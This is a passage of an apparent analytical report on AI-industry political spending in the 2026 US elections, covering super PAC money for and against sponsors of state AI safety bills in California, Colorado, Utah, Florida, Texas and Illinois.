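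Public First funded much of Abundant Future's work. Abundant Future (2026) told the FEC that it had raised $1.04 million in 2026 by 13 May, and Public First's first gift was nearly half of that. In a later filing, the super PAC reported spending $178,000 on the general election as of 25 August. By late October it had spent about $2.2 million, less than the $3 million that Public First had just given it.

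Some news reports misdescribed this $3.5 million. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) says Wiener's campaign received the money, but it went to a super PAC. Other reports said the money was Anthropic's, but Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in candidate elections, so it should have come from the nonprofit's other, mostly anonymous donors.

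Public First's money was also a modest share of the total. *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports at least $18 million in spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. Even if Abundant Future spent every dollar it received from Public First, that would be less than a fifth of the spending behind Wiener.

Chakrabarti used Public First's support to criticize Wiener. According to New India Abroad, he argued that the "AI lobby" was rewarding Wiener for meeting its lobbyists and then weakening California's rules until they were "practically meaningless". After the election, Wiener attributed the support to his record as the first American legislator to get AI rules passed.

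Public First's money was closer to a reward for writing the bills than to counter-spending, since no AI group was attacking Wiener. Legislators weighing the risk of sponsorship may also consider the possibility of similar financial support.

### Leading the Future stayed out

Federal filings show no spending by Leading the Future for or against Wiener. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, updated after the election, lists only Public First's indirect support in his district. Elsewhere in California, Leading the Future's network spent about $600,000 supporting the Democrat Jimmy Panetta and $400,000 supporting the Republican Jay Obernolte.

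The national totals are consistent with this. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the network's spending at $37.3 million across 50 races. The network spent $8.2 million of that opposing Democrats, all of it against Bores.

Filings do not cover all political spending. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, can run issue ads that never appear in FEC reports, and a donor can work through somebody else's committee, as Public First did in Colorado. A quiet contribution to one of Wiener's opponents is possible, but there is no evidence of one, and it could not have frightened other legislators unless they heard about it.

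### Why the network left Wiener alone

The facts behind the likely explanations are mostly documented, but the claim that they led to the network's decision is an inference. Only one explanation has any support from inside the network.

Wiener would have been hard to beat. He had spent almost ten years in the state Senate and five on the Board of Supervisors, and the California Democratic Party endorsed him. By the count of 48 Hills (2026), a local news site that opposed him, Wiener and his allies had five times as much money as Chan in the primary. Bores started from a much weaker position. To eliminate Wiener in June, a super PAC would have had to push him into third place. His strength is a good reason for staying out of the primary, but a weaker one for staying out in November, when he faced a single opponent, who had Pelosi's support. The Information was still calling the general election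 competitive in late June.

Wiener also had friends in the industry. Larsen, Tan and Stoppelman had for years supported his bills to speed up housing construction, according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026). One of his AI bills angered Tan, who still gave to Abundant Future. Wiener also opposed a one-time tax on California's billionaires, which Chan and Chakrabarti supported. Leading the Future's donors may have held back to avoid a fight with their peers, but this is a guess. Larsen's support did not protect Bores, although most of Larsen's money arrived after the attack had begun.

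Wiener's opponents offered the AI industry little. Chakrabarti wanted to turn struggling AI companies into public utilities and thought Wiener's rules were too weak. Chan's support for wealth taxes and her union backing are weaker evidence of how she would vote on frontier models. But a lack of friendlier rivals cannot be the whole explanation, because the same was true in New York, where the network spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of the RAISE Act and another supporter won.

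The network may have learned from the Bores fight, which had brought him national attention and rich allies. This is the only explanation supported by an insider, an anonymous source who told Politico that another attack of that size was unlikely, and the filings are consistent with it. However, California voted three weeks before New York, so the result of the Bores race can explain only the network's absence in the autumn. In the spring, it could have stayed out because of the publicity or to see how its first attack turned out.

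Timing is another possible reason. When Leading the Future named Bores, the RAISE Act was still unsigned, but Newsom had already signed SB 53. Attacking Bores might have influenced a bill that could still be amended, while attacking Wiener could only have punished him for a finished one. Nobody has shown that this timing mattered to the network.

### Rutinel and Colorado's AI law

Rutinel's best-known AI bill, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, addressed discrimination by automated systems rather than frontier AI safety. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. It had no provisions on catastrophic risk, and it could apply to a small program that sorts job applications as well as to a large language model.

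Colorado has since repealed the act and replaced it with looser rules, after a backlash from industry and the Trump administration. Rutinel also sponsored a 2025 bill to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. That bill, which failed, had more in common with SB 53 than the repealed act did.

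In the Democratic primary for Colorado's 8th district, Rutinel faced Shannon Bird, who as a state lawmaker had opposed the 2024 bill because she thought it would stifle innovation. Leading the Future could therefore back a major rival who had taken the industry's side on a state AI law, an option it had lacked in New York and San Francisco. But *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a log of filings that runs to eight days before the primary, shows no spending by the group's network in the district.

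### The AI money in Colorado

A week before the vote, The Information wrote that Rutinel had "just $1 million" in support from AI super PACs. The filings support that figure. Citation Needed's *Colorado* gives the exact sum as $976,940, all from You Can Push Back, whose only donor is Larsen.

The real figure was about three times as high. The day after Rutinel won the 30 June primary, Transformer reported that Public First Action had given $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The fund had spent $1 million on ads for Rutinel and $1 million on ads against Bird. It did not have to disclose the source of the money until later in July. Public First confirmed the transfer and said the fund had chosen the ads, which were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights.

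This was legal, but Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center compared the tactic to "pop-up" super PACs, which donors set up just before an election so that their names come out only after it. Public First may have had a practical reason to be discreet. The New York Times had reported that House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, was discouraging the leading AI groups from spending in the district. That may also have helped keep Leading the Future away.

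Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) uses a wider definition and counts $5.5 million from groups with ties to the technology industry. That total includes $1.3 million from Somos PAC, a Latino-led group that had received $2 million from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife through a related nonprofit. Nothing links their gift to Rutinel's AI bills. Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI personally gave another $265,000 directly to his campaign, most of it from Anthropic's staff. Bird, who told Axios that the district "isn't for sale", benefited from about $1.7 million in spending by groups that support women candidates and abortion rights.

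Rutinel had been the favourite on the prediction market Kalshi since December, so he might well have won the primary without the outside money. In November he beat Gabe Evans, the one-term Republican incumbent, on a night when Democrats won control of Congress. Doerfler (2026), in *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win*, called the victory decisive. Leading the Future spent nothing against Rutinel. Evans was not among the eight candidates on whom it spent most, so any support for him was below $1 million.

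### Three bill authors compared

| | Bores | Wiener | Rutinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI bills | RAISE Act | SB 1047 and SB 53 | Colorado AI Act; failed whistleblower bill |
| Subject | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination; frontier company whistleblowers |
| Leading the Future's spending against | $8.2 million | None | None |
| Support from AI-linked groups | $18–19 million | $3.5 million, through Abundant Future | About $3 million |
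| Main primary rival's record on AI | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | Chakrabarti wanted stricter rules; Chan's is unclear | Opposed the Colorado AI Act |
| Primary | Lost by 4 points | First of 11 | Won |
| General election | | Won | Won |

Writing a state AI law does not guarantee an attack, even on the country's most prominent author of such laws. The attack on Bores also did not deter Wiener or Rutinel from speaking about AI. Rutinel said in a debate that Coloradans needed someone who would "stand up to these artificial intelligence companies". After his victory, Wiener opposed broad preemption of state laws and called for audits and a compulsory kill switch, which resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. Both men had already committed themselves to the issue, though, so they are poor evidence of how a legislator with no AI record would react.

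Three candidates are far too few to estimate a bill author's risk of being targeted. If one of three randomly sampled bill authors were attacked, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91%. These three are not a random sample, because they are all Democrats who chose to run for Congress in the same year.

The attack may not explain why the one target lost and the other two won. A group that wants a quick victory will choose a candidate who looks beatable, so its targets would lose more often than other bill authors even if its ads had no effect.

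The three races were also connected, because if Leading the Future meant the attack on Bores as a warning to everyone, it had less reason to attack Wiener or Rutinel. Its absence from their races could mean that it had given up on threats or that it thought the attack on Bores was enough.

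## Doug Fiefia in Utah and the governor's race in Florida

Bores, Wiener and Rutinel are Democrats, so defying President Trump on AI did them little harm within their own party. Republican legislators who want to regulate AI have to worry about the White House as well as the super PACs. In Utah, the White House pressed Representative Doug Fiefia to drop a frontier AI safety bill. The bill died, but Fiefia later won a seat in the state Senate. In Florida, the Speaker of the House blocked Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, and both AI networks then spent money on the same candidate to succeed DeSantis.

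### What Fiefia's bill would have required

Fiefia worked at Google as a salesperson and later managed a team that helped other companies use one of its early AI models. The Associated Press reported in *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026) that he came away believing large technology companies put profit ahead of people. He entered the Utah House in 2025 and co-chairs an AI task force for younger state legislators that also includes Bores.

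His bill, HB 286, closely followed California's SB 53. Its main duties would have applied to developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and had at least $500 million in yearly revenue (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). Each would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it would have had to send the state a summary of the risks from models it used internally.

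The bill set the same deadlines as California for reporting incidents and protected employees who reported safety concerns. It did not ban the release of any model or require a yearly outside audit, but a developer had to describe in its plan how it used third parties to assess risks.

HB 286 was stricter than SB 53 in a few places. Developers would have had to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if it hurt nobody. The maximum fine would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill would also have required a child protection plan from developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors.

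Fiefia emphasised the part of the bill about children. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that he told the House about a teenager who had died after using a chatbot. Fiefia said its maker had rushed it out to beat a competitor. His opponents could reasonably answer that most of the bill concerned other risks. State Senator Daniel McCay, whom Fiefia was about to challenge in a primary, pointed to the whistleblower rules and risk disclosures and told the Associated Press that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business."

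### The White House memo

A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. Meanwhile, White House officials urged Fiefia in several conversations over about two weeks not to move the bill forward, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios that the officials had proposed no changes that might make the bill acceptable, and that one of them had said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

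On 12 February 2026, the White House sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) states that the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and calls it "unfixable". Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws in late 2025, but the memo made no legal argument and threatened no penalty.

Days later, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside. The House never took a final vote, so the bill never reached Governor Spencer Cox. Speaker Mike Schultz said that legislators would keep studying the idea and that he understood the administration's concerns. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Cox, also a Republican, objected to the interference.

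The White House's opposition is the best explanation for the bill's failure. The bill had unanimous support in committee and stalled within days of the memo, and Schultz's comment suggests that the memo mattered to House leaders. The legislature was still interested in regulating AI, since News From The States reports that bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots continued to advance. Some leaders may have shared McCay's doubts about HB 286, but those doubts alone probably don't explain why it stalled so soon after the memo.

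Super PAC money is a much weaker explanation. Leading the Future took McCay's side in April, about two months after the memo. Its campaign against Bores had begun in November 2025, so Utah legislators could have known about that threat, but the committee still approved the bill.

AI bills also stalled in Louisiana and Missouri, two other Republican states, and the Associated Press attributes this to resistance from the Trump administration. But it found that Trump's efforts had not reduced the number of AI proposals in state legislatures, which was above 1,000.

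### Fiefia's campaign for the state Senate

Fiefia made AI a central issue in his challenge to McCay. "It's coming, it's here and it's going to be our biggest fight," he told Republican activists in April. When they asked about defying Trump, he answered that defending states' rights mattered most when a fellow Republican held power. He said he agreed with much of Trump's tax policy but thought the president was wrong to want no regulation of AI.

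Axios reported after the June vote that he also campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. According to The Hill, McCay was the only Utah legislator among the state candidates Leading the Future endorsed that spring.

Fiefia won the Republican primary for the state Senate on 23 June with 7,038 votes (69.5%) to McCay's 3,088 (30.5%), according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Axios wrote that he had "won election" to the Senate when he had won only the primary. In November he beat the Democrat A. Dane Anderson by about 55% to 45% in preliminary results, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*.

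No public report shows an AI committee buying ads for or against either man. Shortly before the primary, Deseret News (2026) counted more than $1.3 million in Utah spending by the two networks, all of it on congressional races. Public First's Republican committee spent nearly $880,000 supporting Representative Celeste Maloy, and Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate reserved $450,000 of ads for Ben McAdams. Those totals would not include spending on a state Senate race, so the networks could have made a small contribution to McCay's side.

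Leading the Future could easily have spent more on McCay's primary. The $8.1 million it spent against Bores equals about $800 for every vote cast in that primary. Its reasons are unknown, but it may have judged that McCay was already losing or that visible AI industry spending would help Fiefia's argument.

Fiefia's victory had causes besides AI. McCay blamed high prices and anger at incumbents, and told the Salt Lake Tribune that voters disliked his bill to subsidise professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City. A political consultant said McCay had lost conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. In the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), Fiefia listed affordability, growth and protecting children online as the issues he heard about most.

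Another primary on the same day suggests that the general mood mattered a lot. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) reports that Adams lost his seat after helping to approve an unpopular data centre. About 66% of voters in his primary chose one of his two challengers, not far below the 69.5% who voted against McCay, so an incumbent with no AI bill to oppose might have done nearly as badly.

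Even so, a Republican who had openly defied the White House on AI won a Republican primary by 39 points. The administration had stopped his bill without making him unpopular with the party's voters. Other Republicans might conclude that sponsoring such a bill is safe but has little point if their leaders won't allow a vote.

Maloy's role complicates the division between the two networks. Deseret News reports that she acted as a go-between for Utah's legislators and the White House after the administration blocked the bill. Public First's committee then made her one of the country's largest beneficiaries of AI spending up to that point. Chris Stewart, who runs the committee and once employed her, said he was "disappointed" by the White House's intervention. He may have thought it more useful to support someone who could talk to both sides than a critic of the president.

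### DeSantis's AI bill of rights

Governor DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", SB 482, was mainly about consumers and children, so it was not a frontier AI safety bill. According to WPTV, it would have required companies to tell users when they were dealing with AI, given parents more control over their children's use of AI, and required consent before anyone generated a person's likeness. WLRN (2026) reports that it would also have banned companion chatbots for minors.

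The Florida Senate passed the bill overwhelmingly in March 2026, but Speaker Daniel Perez would not bring it to the House floor. LegiScan's *FL S0482* (2026) records that the bill died on 13 March, the last day of the regular session. DeSantis tried again in a special session that opened on 28 April. Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill a second time and the House again refused to consider it.

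Perez gave several reasons. In February, he said he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech" (Hughes, 2026, *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House*). In March, he linked the House's position to the White House's. During the special session, he cited Trump's executive order and argued that AI was "bigger than just one state". He also objected that nobody had filed the bill before the session began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Session Won't Include AI, Vaccine Bills* (2026).

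Perez and DeSantis had also been feuding for a long time. The House rejected DeSantis's bill on vaccine exemptions in both sessions, which Trump's AI policy cannot explain. DeSantis was in his last year as governor, and Axios judged that his power had collapsed since he lost to Trump in the 2024 presidential primaries. He still got some of what he wanted, and in May he signed a law requiring large data centres to pay their own energy and water costs (Fortune, 2026).

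Perez stopped the AI bill, but it is unclear how much he did so for Trump's sake. Florida has no known equivalent of the Utah memo. Trump's position may have persuaded Perez, or given him a respectable reason to turn down a rival, which he wanted to do anyway.

DeSantis suspected a different motive and accused House Republicans of catering to the "Big Tech cartel". Leading the Future endorsed Perez and two other House Republicans in April, but Perez had already let the bill die once by then, so the endorsement looks more like approval of his decision than its cause. Florida's senators passed the bill again less than two months after Leading the Future had put $3 million into the state, so if the network hoped to frighten them, it failed.

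In both states, a few leaders blocked a vote on a bill that might well have passed. Pressuring a leader is therefore far more efficient than a super PAC campaign, which would have to frighten dozens of members to get the same result. Because the House never voted, those members avoided taking a public position, and voters who wanted the bill cannot look up who opposed it.

### Why both networks backed Byron Donalds

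Term limits prevented DeSantis from running again. Representative Byron Donalds, a Republican Trump had endorsed early, led the race to replace DeSantis. In February 2026, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Donalds, and Public First Action began buying ads for him in mid-July. By mid-August each side had spent more than $2 million on ads, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026).

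The public record accounts for only part of the $5 million that Leading the Future pledged. On 4 March the network sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee chaired by Sarasota County's property appraiser, Bill Furst, whose listed address is an office supply shop. The committee soon spent $2 million on ads for Donalds and had no other donor as of April, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026). Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) reports that the network did not reply to a question about the rest of the pledge.

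Leading the Future's ads promoted Trump's endorsement of Donalds and never mentioned AI. Public First's ads praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. Jenkins notes that they also cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

Each network had some reason to count Donalds as an ally. In private conversations and questionnaires, he endorsed a light-touch federal standard, which Leading the Future wants. He also supported DeSantis's approach, privately and publicly, and argued that states need to protect children from AI. Explaining his disagreement with Trump in June, he said, "I understand what the president wants to accomplish, I really do," but added that getting good policy through Congress was "so difficult", according to Politico's report as repeated by The Daily BS (2026).

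These positions are compatible if Donalds thinks states should act only until Congress does. Stewart described Donalds's view in much the same way, saying he wanted a role for states "especially absent the federal government being more urgent". That is weaker than opposing preemption in principle, because a governor who objects mainly to Congress's slowness might accept almost any federal AI law once it passed, including one that Public First considers inadequate.

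Donalds's strong polling probably attracted the networks as much as his views did. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, which works to reduce the influence of money in politics, told Insurance Journal that the two networks disagree about AI but "agree money gets you in the room". This fits Chamon and Kaplan's prediction that interest groups will pay likely winners in lopsided races. But with two rival groups paying him, Donalds had little reason to commit to either. His spokesman said that he "answers to no one but the people of Florida".

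Access to a governor may help Leading the Future more than it helps Public First. A governor who opposes regulation can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, but one who favours it may be unable to get a bill passed. DeSantis could not get his AI bill through the House even with the Senate's support. Leading the Future was also interested in the Kansas governor's race. Jenkins reports that it spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the state Senate, who won the Republican primary.

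Donalds's clearest change during the campaign was on data centres. In the spring he said that "Florida should lead" on AI and signalled support for building more data centres. By July, after Republican rivals had accused him of being too friendly to data centres, he was running an ad that promised to block any that did not protect residents and their finances. The most likely cause was public anger over data centres, a subject neither network had focused on in its ads.

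Donalds won the primary on 18 August (Barrow, 2026, *GOP Rep. Donalds will run against Democrat Jolly*). In November he beat David Jolly, a former Republican congressman who had become a Democrat. Donalds led by 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race, in a state that Trump had carried by 13 points two years earlier. Cameron and Commander (2026), in *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*, name affordability as the main issue, including the costs of home insurance and data centres.

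The AI money probably did not decide the election, despite the close result. Sides and colleagues estimated that a vote in a governor's race costs $125. At that rate, the roughly $4 million that the two networks had spent by mid-August would have won about 32,000 votes. If 8 million people voted, Donalds led by about 112,000 votes when the race was called. Much of the advertising also ran before the primary, months before most voters chose between him and Jolly.

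## Meta's and Google's money in state legislative races

Leading the Future and Public First spent most of their money on congressional races, while Meta concentrated on the state legislatures that were passing AI laws. Meta set up several super PACs for state candidates and funded another with Google. Most of this money helped candidates the companies expected to be friendly. No public report shows either company attacking a sitting sponsor of a frontier AI safety bill in a state race.

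### Meta's committees

Meta launched its national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53. According to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025), the committee planned to support state candidates from both parties, and a Meta spokesperson said the company was investing "tens of millions". Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, were to run it. Because the committee works only on state races, voters can't follow its spending through the FEC.

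Meta said it was responding to the volume of state legislation. It told CIO Dive that more than 1,100 AI-related bills had been introduced in 2025 and warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation. Few of those bills dealt with catastrophic risk, and many covered subjects such as chatbots, children's safety and privacy, which affect a social media company's daily business more directly than frontier AI safety does.

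Meta has a separate committee for California, called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* reports that Meta feared the state's regulatory environment could "block AI progress". Meta later gave reporters a broader purpose, saying the committee would help candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry", according to the Pleasanton Weekly. That description could include candidates who favour rules on catastrophic risk.

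Two smaller committees each work with one party. Forge the Future supports Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow supported Democrats in Illinois.

Jenkins cites a New York Times report that Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates this election cycle. The Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026) mentions a $45 million investment by Meta, which probably covers both the national and Texas committees. ProPublica's database of political groups' filings shows a similar amount, $46 million from Meta over two years.

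That would leave about $20 million for the California committee. The estimate fits the Pleasanton Weekly's finding that Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 California committees in 2025, including $5 million to the committee it shares with Google.

This is company money, whereas Leading the Future's largest gifts came from a venture capital firm, its founders and the Brockmans. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, said technology money previously reached elections mainly through executives' personal donations and corporate PACs. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, she called the new approach "a real experiment".

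### California Leads and Grow California

Meta and Google each put $5 million into California Leads, a super PAC for state legislative races. The only other early donor was the venture capital firm SV Angel. The committee had over $9.5 million in cash at the end of 2025 and was still described as a $10 million super PAC in the summer of 2026. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that it had spent $17 million by November.

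An even larger committee, Grow California, spent $24 million. Its main donors are the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Both committees backed moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. But Larsen also paid for ads supporting Alex Bores and gave to the super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, so Grow California's money should not all be counted as opposition to AI safety laws.

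| Committee | Main donors | Whom it supports | Known sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | State candidates of both parties | Probably about $45 million from Meta, including money for its state arms |
| Forge the Future | Meta | Texas Republicans | Over $1.2 million spent before the March primary |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Meta | Illinois Democrats | About $750,000 spent before the March primary |
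| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Meta | Californians of any party | Probably about $20 million from Meta |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | Mostly moderate Democrats | $17 million spent |
| Grow California | Larsen and Draper | Moderate Democrats | $24 million spent |

Meta's California committee gave some of the money set aside for candidates to a campaign for affordable housing bonds. State records published by the FPPC (2026), California's campaign finance regulator, show a contribution of $602,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to the same campaign, though the companies disagree about AI rules.

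### Where the money went

By August 2026, more than $20 million in AI money had gone to state-level races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to a Tech Oversight Project count reported by Jenkins. AI-focused committees had spent $55.5 million on federal races by then, so state races accounted for over a quarter of the combined total. The state money went largely to races in Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. Those states do not include New York and Utah, where legislators had sponsored two of the best-known frontier AI safety bills.

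California received the most attention. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that outside groups had spent more than $128 million on the state's legislative races by 29 October, up from $74.2 million in 2022, and that technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to those groups. Wolffe later estimated that Silicon Valley companies and investors had spent at least $50 million. That figure is much larger than the Tech Oversight Project's because it includes the autumn campaign and donors whose main business isn't AI.

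Most of the outside money in California went either to districts that were competitive between the parties or to safely Democratic districts where two Democrats with different politics were on the November ballot, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026). California's top-two primary allows such same-party races. Business groups can't expect to elect a Republican in a safe seat, but they can help choose which Democrat wins.

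Technology money also reached candidates through committees with local names. California Leads supported Esmeralda Soria, a Democrat running for the state Senate, and Uber's committee spent $164,000 on her behalf. Valley Voices for Soria, which described itself as a coalition of technology and housing providers, spent another $348,000, according to filings compiled by CalMatters (2026).

### Two California contests

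The clearest attack came in Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Ada Briceño, a labour leader and former hotel worker, had endorsements from the California Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. She told Wolffe that she was well ahead of Mark Pulido, a Democratic city councillor from Cerritos, in her own April polls.

Between 9 April and the 2 June primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000, so outside groups accounted for about 94% of the spending on his side. Two card rooms spent $500,000 supporting Briceño. Pulido advanced and won the seat in November.

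Briceño says the money was "absolutely" the reason Pulido survived the primary. She has an obvious interest in that explanation and has not published the polls. But it is plausible, because neither candidate was well known across the district and voters in a primary between two Democrats cannot decide by party.

There is little sign that the contest was about AI safety. Neither candidate was in the legislature, so neither had sponsored or voted on a frontier AI safety bill. Airbnb might have opposed a former hotel worker from the labour movement simply because it competes with hotels. The companies may also have expected a union-backed legislator to support rules on workplace technology. None of this shows how Briceño would have voted on a bill like SB 53.

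In Senate District 10, which includes part of Silicon Valley, the technology industry backed Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councillor. He received $3.41 million in support from technology committees and investors during the primary, according to Holtzclaw (2026), *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off*, an expanded version of Wolffe's report. Democrats Anne Kepner, a lawyer and consumer advocate, and David Cohen, a San José council member, failed to advance. Sakakihara won in November. Again, none of these candidates was a state legislator whom the industry could punish for an AI bill.

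At least nine Democrats backed by business won seats in the 120-member legislature. Their votes could matter in committee or on a close bill, but none has yet voted on a frontier AI safety bill. The companies' record was mixed, since California Leads also supported several Republicans who lost, including State Senator Tony Strickland and Assembly member Greg Wallis. By late May, union committees had spent about $292,000 supporting Leila Namvar, who was running against Wallis, according to filings compiled by CalMatters (2026).

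After the June primaries, KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* judged that most candidates favoured by the technology industry had fallen short. Wolffe reported in November that almost all the candidates the industry favoured had won. KQED assessed races for every office, while Wolffe covered only the legislature. A November count also leaves out candidates who lost in June, which makes the donors look more successful.

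### Texas and Illinois

In Texas, Forge the Future used Meta's money to support candidates in the Republican primaries. Meta gave it $1.365 million in February 2026 alone, according to Waltens, in *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million Into Texas Republican Primaries*. The filings list these beneficiaries:

| Candidate | Office sought | Spending in support |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | $495,000 |
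| Trent Ashby | State Senate | $194,000 |
| David Cook | State Senate | $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | $152,000 |
| Eight incumbents | State House | About $9,000 to $38,000 each |

The largest sum went to Hancock, a candidate for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer and tax collector, who wouldn't vote on AI bills. The Houston Chronicle reports that Forge the Future's ad for him was about keeping taxes low and did not mention AI or data centres. Meta owns data centre campuses in Texas, so it has a stake in the state's taxes and infrastructure as well as its AI laws.

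The House incumbents received much less, but those who win re-election will vote in the 2027 session. The Texas Tribune reports that the leaders of both chambers have made data centres a priority for that session. Spending $30,000 on an incumbent makes sense if the aim is goodwill from someone who will probably be there for the vote. Waltens notes that Meta has not published a list of what it wants from the Texas legislature, so its spending can't be tied to any particular bill.

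The Meta-funded committee Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 on four Democratic primaries for the Illinois House, and only one of its candidates won, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a Chicago seat, while Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and sitting representative Jamie Andrade lost.

The three losers also had help from a committee funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel. That committee's candidates won seven of ten races, so outside money did not generally make candidates lose. Meta may have chosen weak candidates, or its ads may not have worked, but four races are too few to tell which.

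### Whether anyone attacked a sponsor

Few of the best-known sponsors of frontier AI safety bills were available as targets in state races. Bores and Wiener were running for Congress. Doug Fiefia ran for the Utah Senate, but no AI committee is known to have bought ads in that race. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, but Meta and Google spent little of their money in New York.

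State records are scattered, so a small attack on a sponsor could have escaped notice. But an attack meant to frighten other legislators would need publicity, and the campaign against Bores received national coverage within days. The lack of similar coverage is reasonable evidence that neither company tried to frighten legislators by attacking a sponsor in a state race.

The reported disputes also mostly concerned laws other than frontier AI safety bills. Johnson and Kimelman describe technology companies lobbying on half a dozen California data centre bills as well as on AI regulation. Meta may oppose bills about chatbots and children that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A legislature that became friendlier to Meta might reject a chatbot bill and still pass another disclosure law for frontier developers.

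Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that AI committees were choosing "kindred spirits" instead of trying to change opponents' minds. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, thought policymakers might also become afraid to anger the industry. Both were talking about Congress, but Meta's choices in Texas and Illinois fit Roberts's description better.

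Briceño's defeat could still make California legislators who are considering AI bills fear that the same donors will unite against them. It showed that several companies, whatever their individual reasons, can together spend over $9 million against one state Assembly candidate. California Leads' strategist, Nathan Click, told Wolffe that "we aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028", according to Holtzclaw.

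### Leading the Future's endorsements and the other side

According to Jenkins, the 18 Republicans whom Leading the Future endorsed for state legislatures came from Texas, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi, Utah, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. One was Daniel McCay, the Utah senator who lost his primary to Fiefia by 39 points. No published count covers how the whole group fared, so McCay's defeat is weak evidence of how much an endorsement helps.

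An endorsement costs almost nothing and need not come with ads. It can lead other donors to a candidate and show friendly legislators that the network has noticed them. It threatens the candidate's opponent only if the opponent expects money to follow. Leading the Future listed only Republicans, even though it supports both parties in Congress. Its allies among Democratic state legislators would have to look elsewhere for help, perhaps to Meta.

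Supporters of AI regulation spent much less on state legislative races. Outside Florida's race for governor, Public First concentrated on Congress, and Jenkins reports that the group announced $15 million in July to support a dozen Republican members. No public record shows its network paying for ads in a state legislative race.

In California, the group Tech Equity Action attacked the industry's spending. One of its ads showed caricatures of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos carved into a mock Mount Rushmore. Wolffe found that such criticism had not stopped the industry's candidates in legislative races, despite voters' distrust of AI and billionaires.

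Unions are the most likely source of counter-spending for Democratic legislators, and they supported candidates whom technology donors opposed. But unions choose candidates for many reasons, so a sponsor of a frontier AI safety bill can't assume they will help. A sponsor seeking re-election also couldn't expect anything close to the nearly $19 million that three AI-focused committees spent supporting Bores, according to Jenkins.

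### What a legislative seat costs

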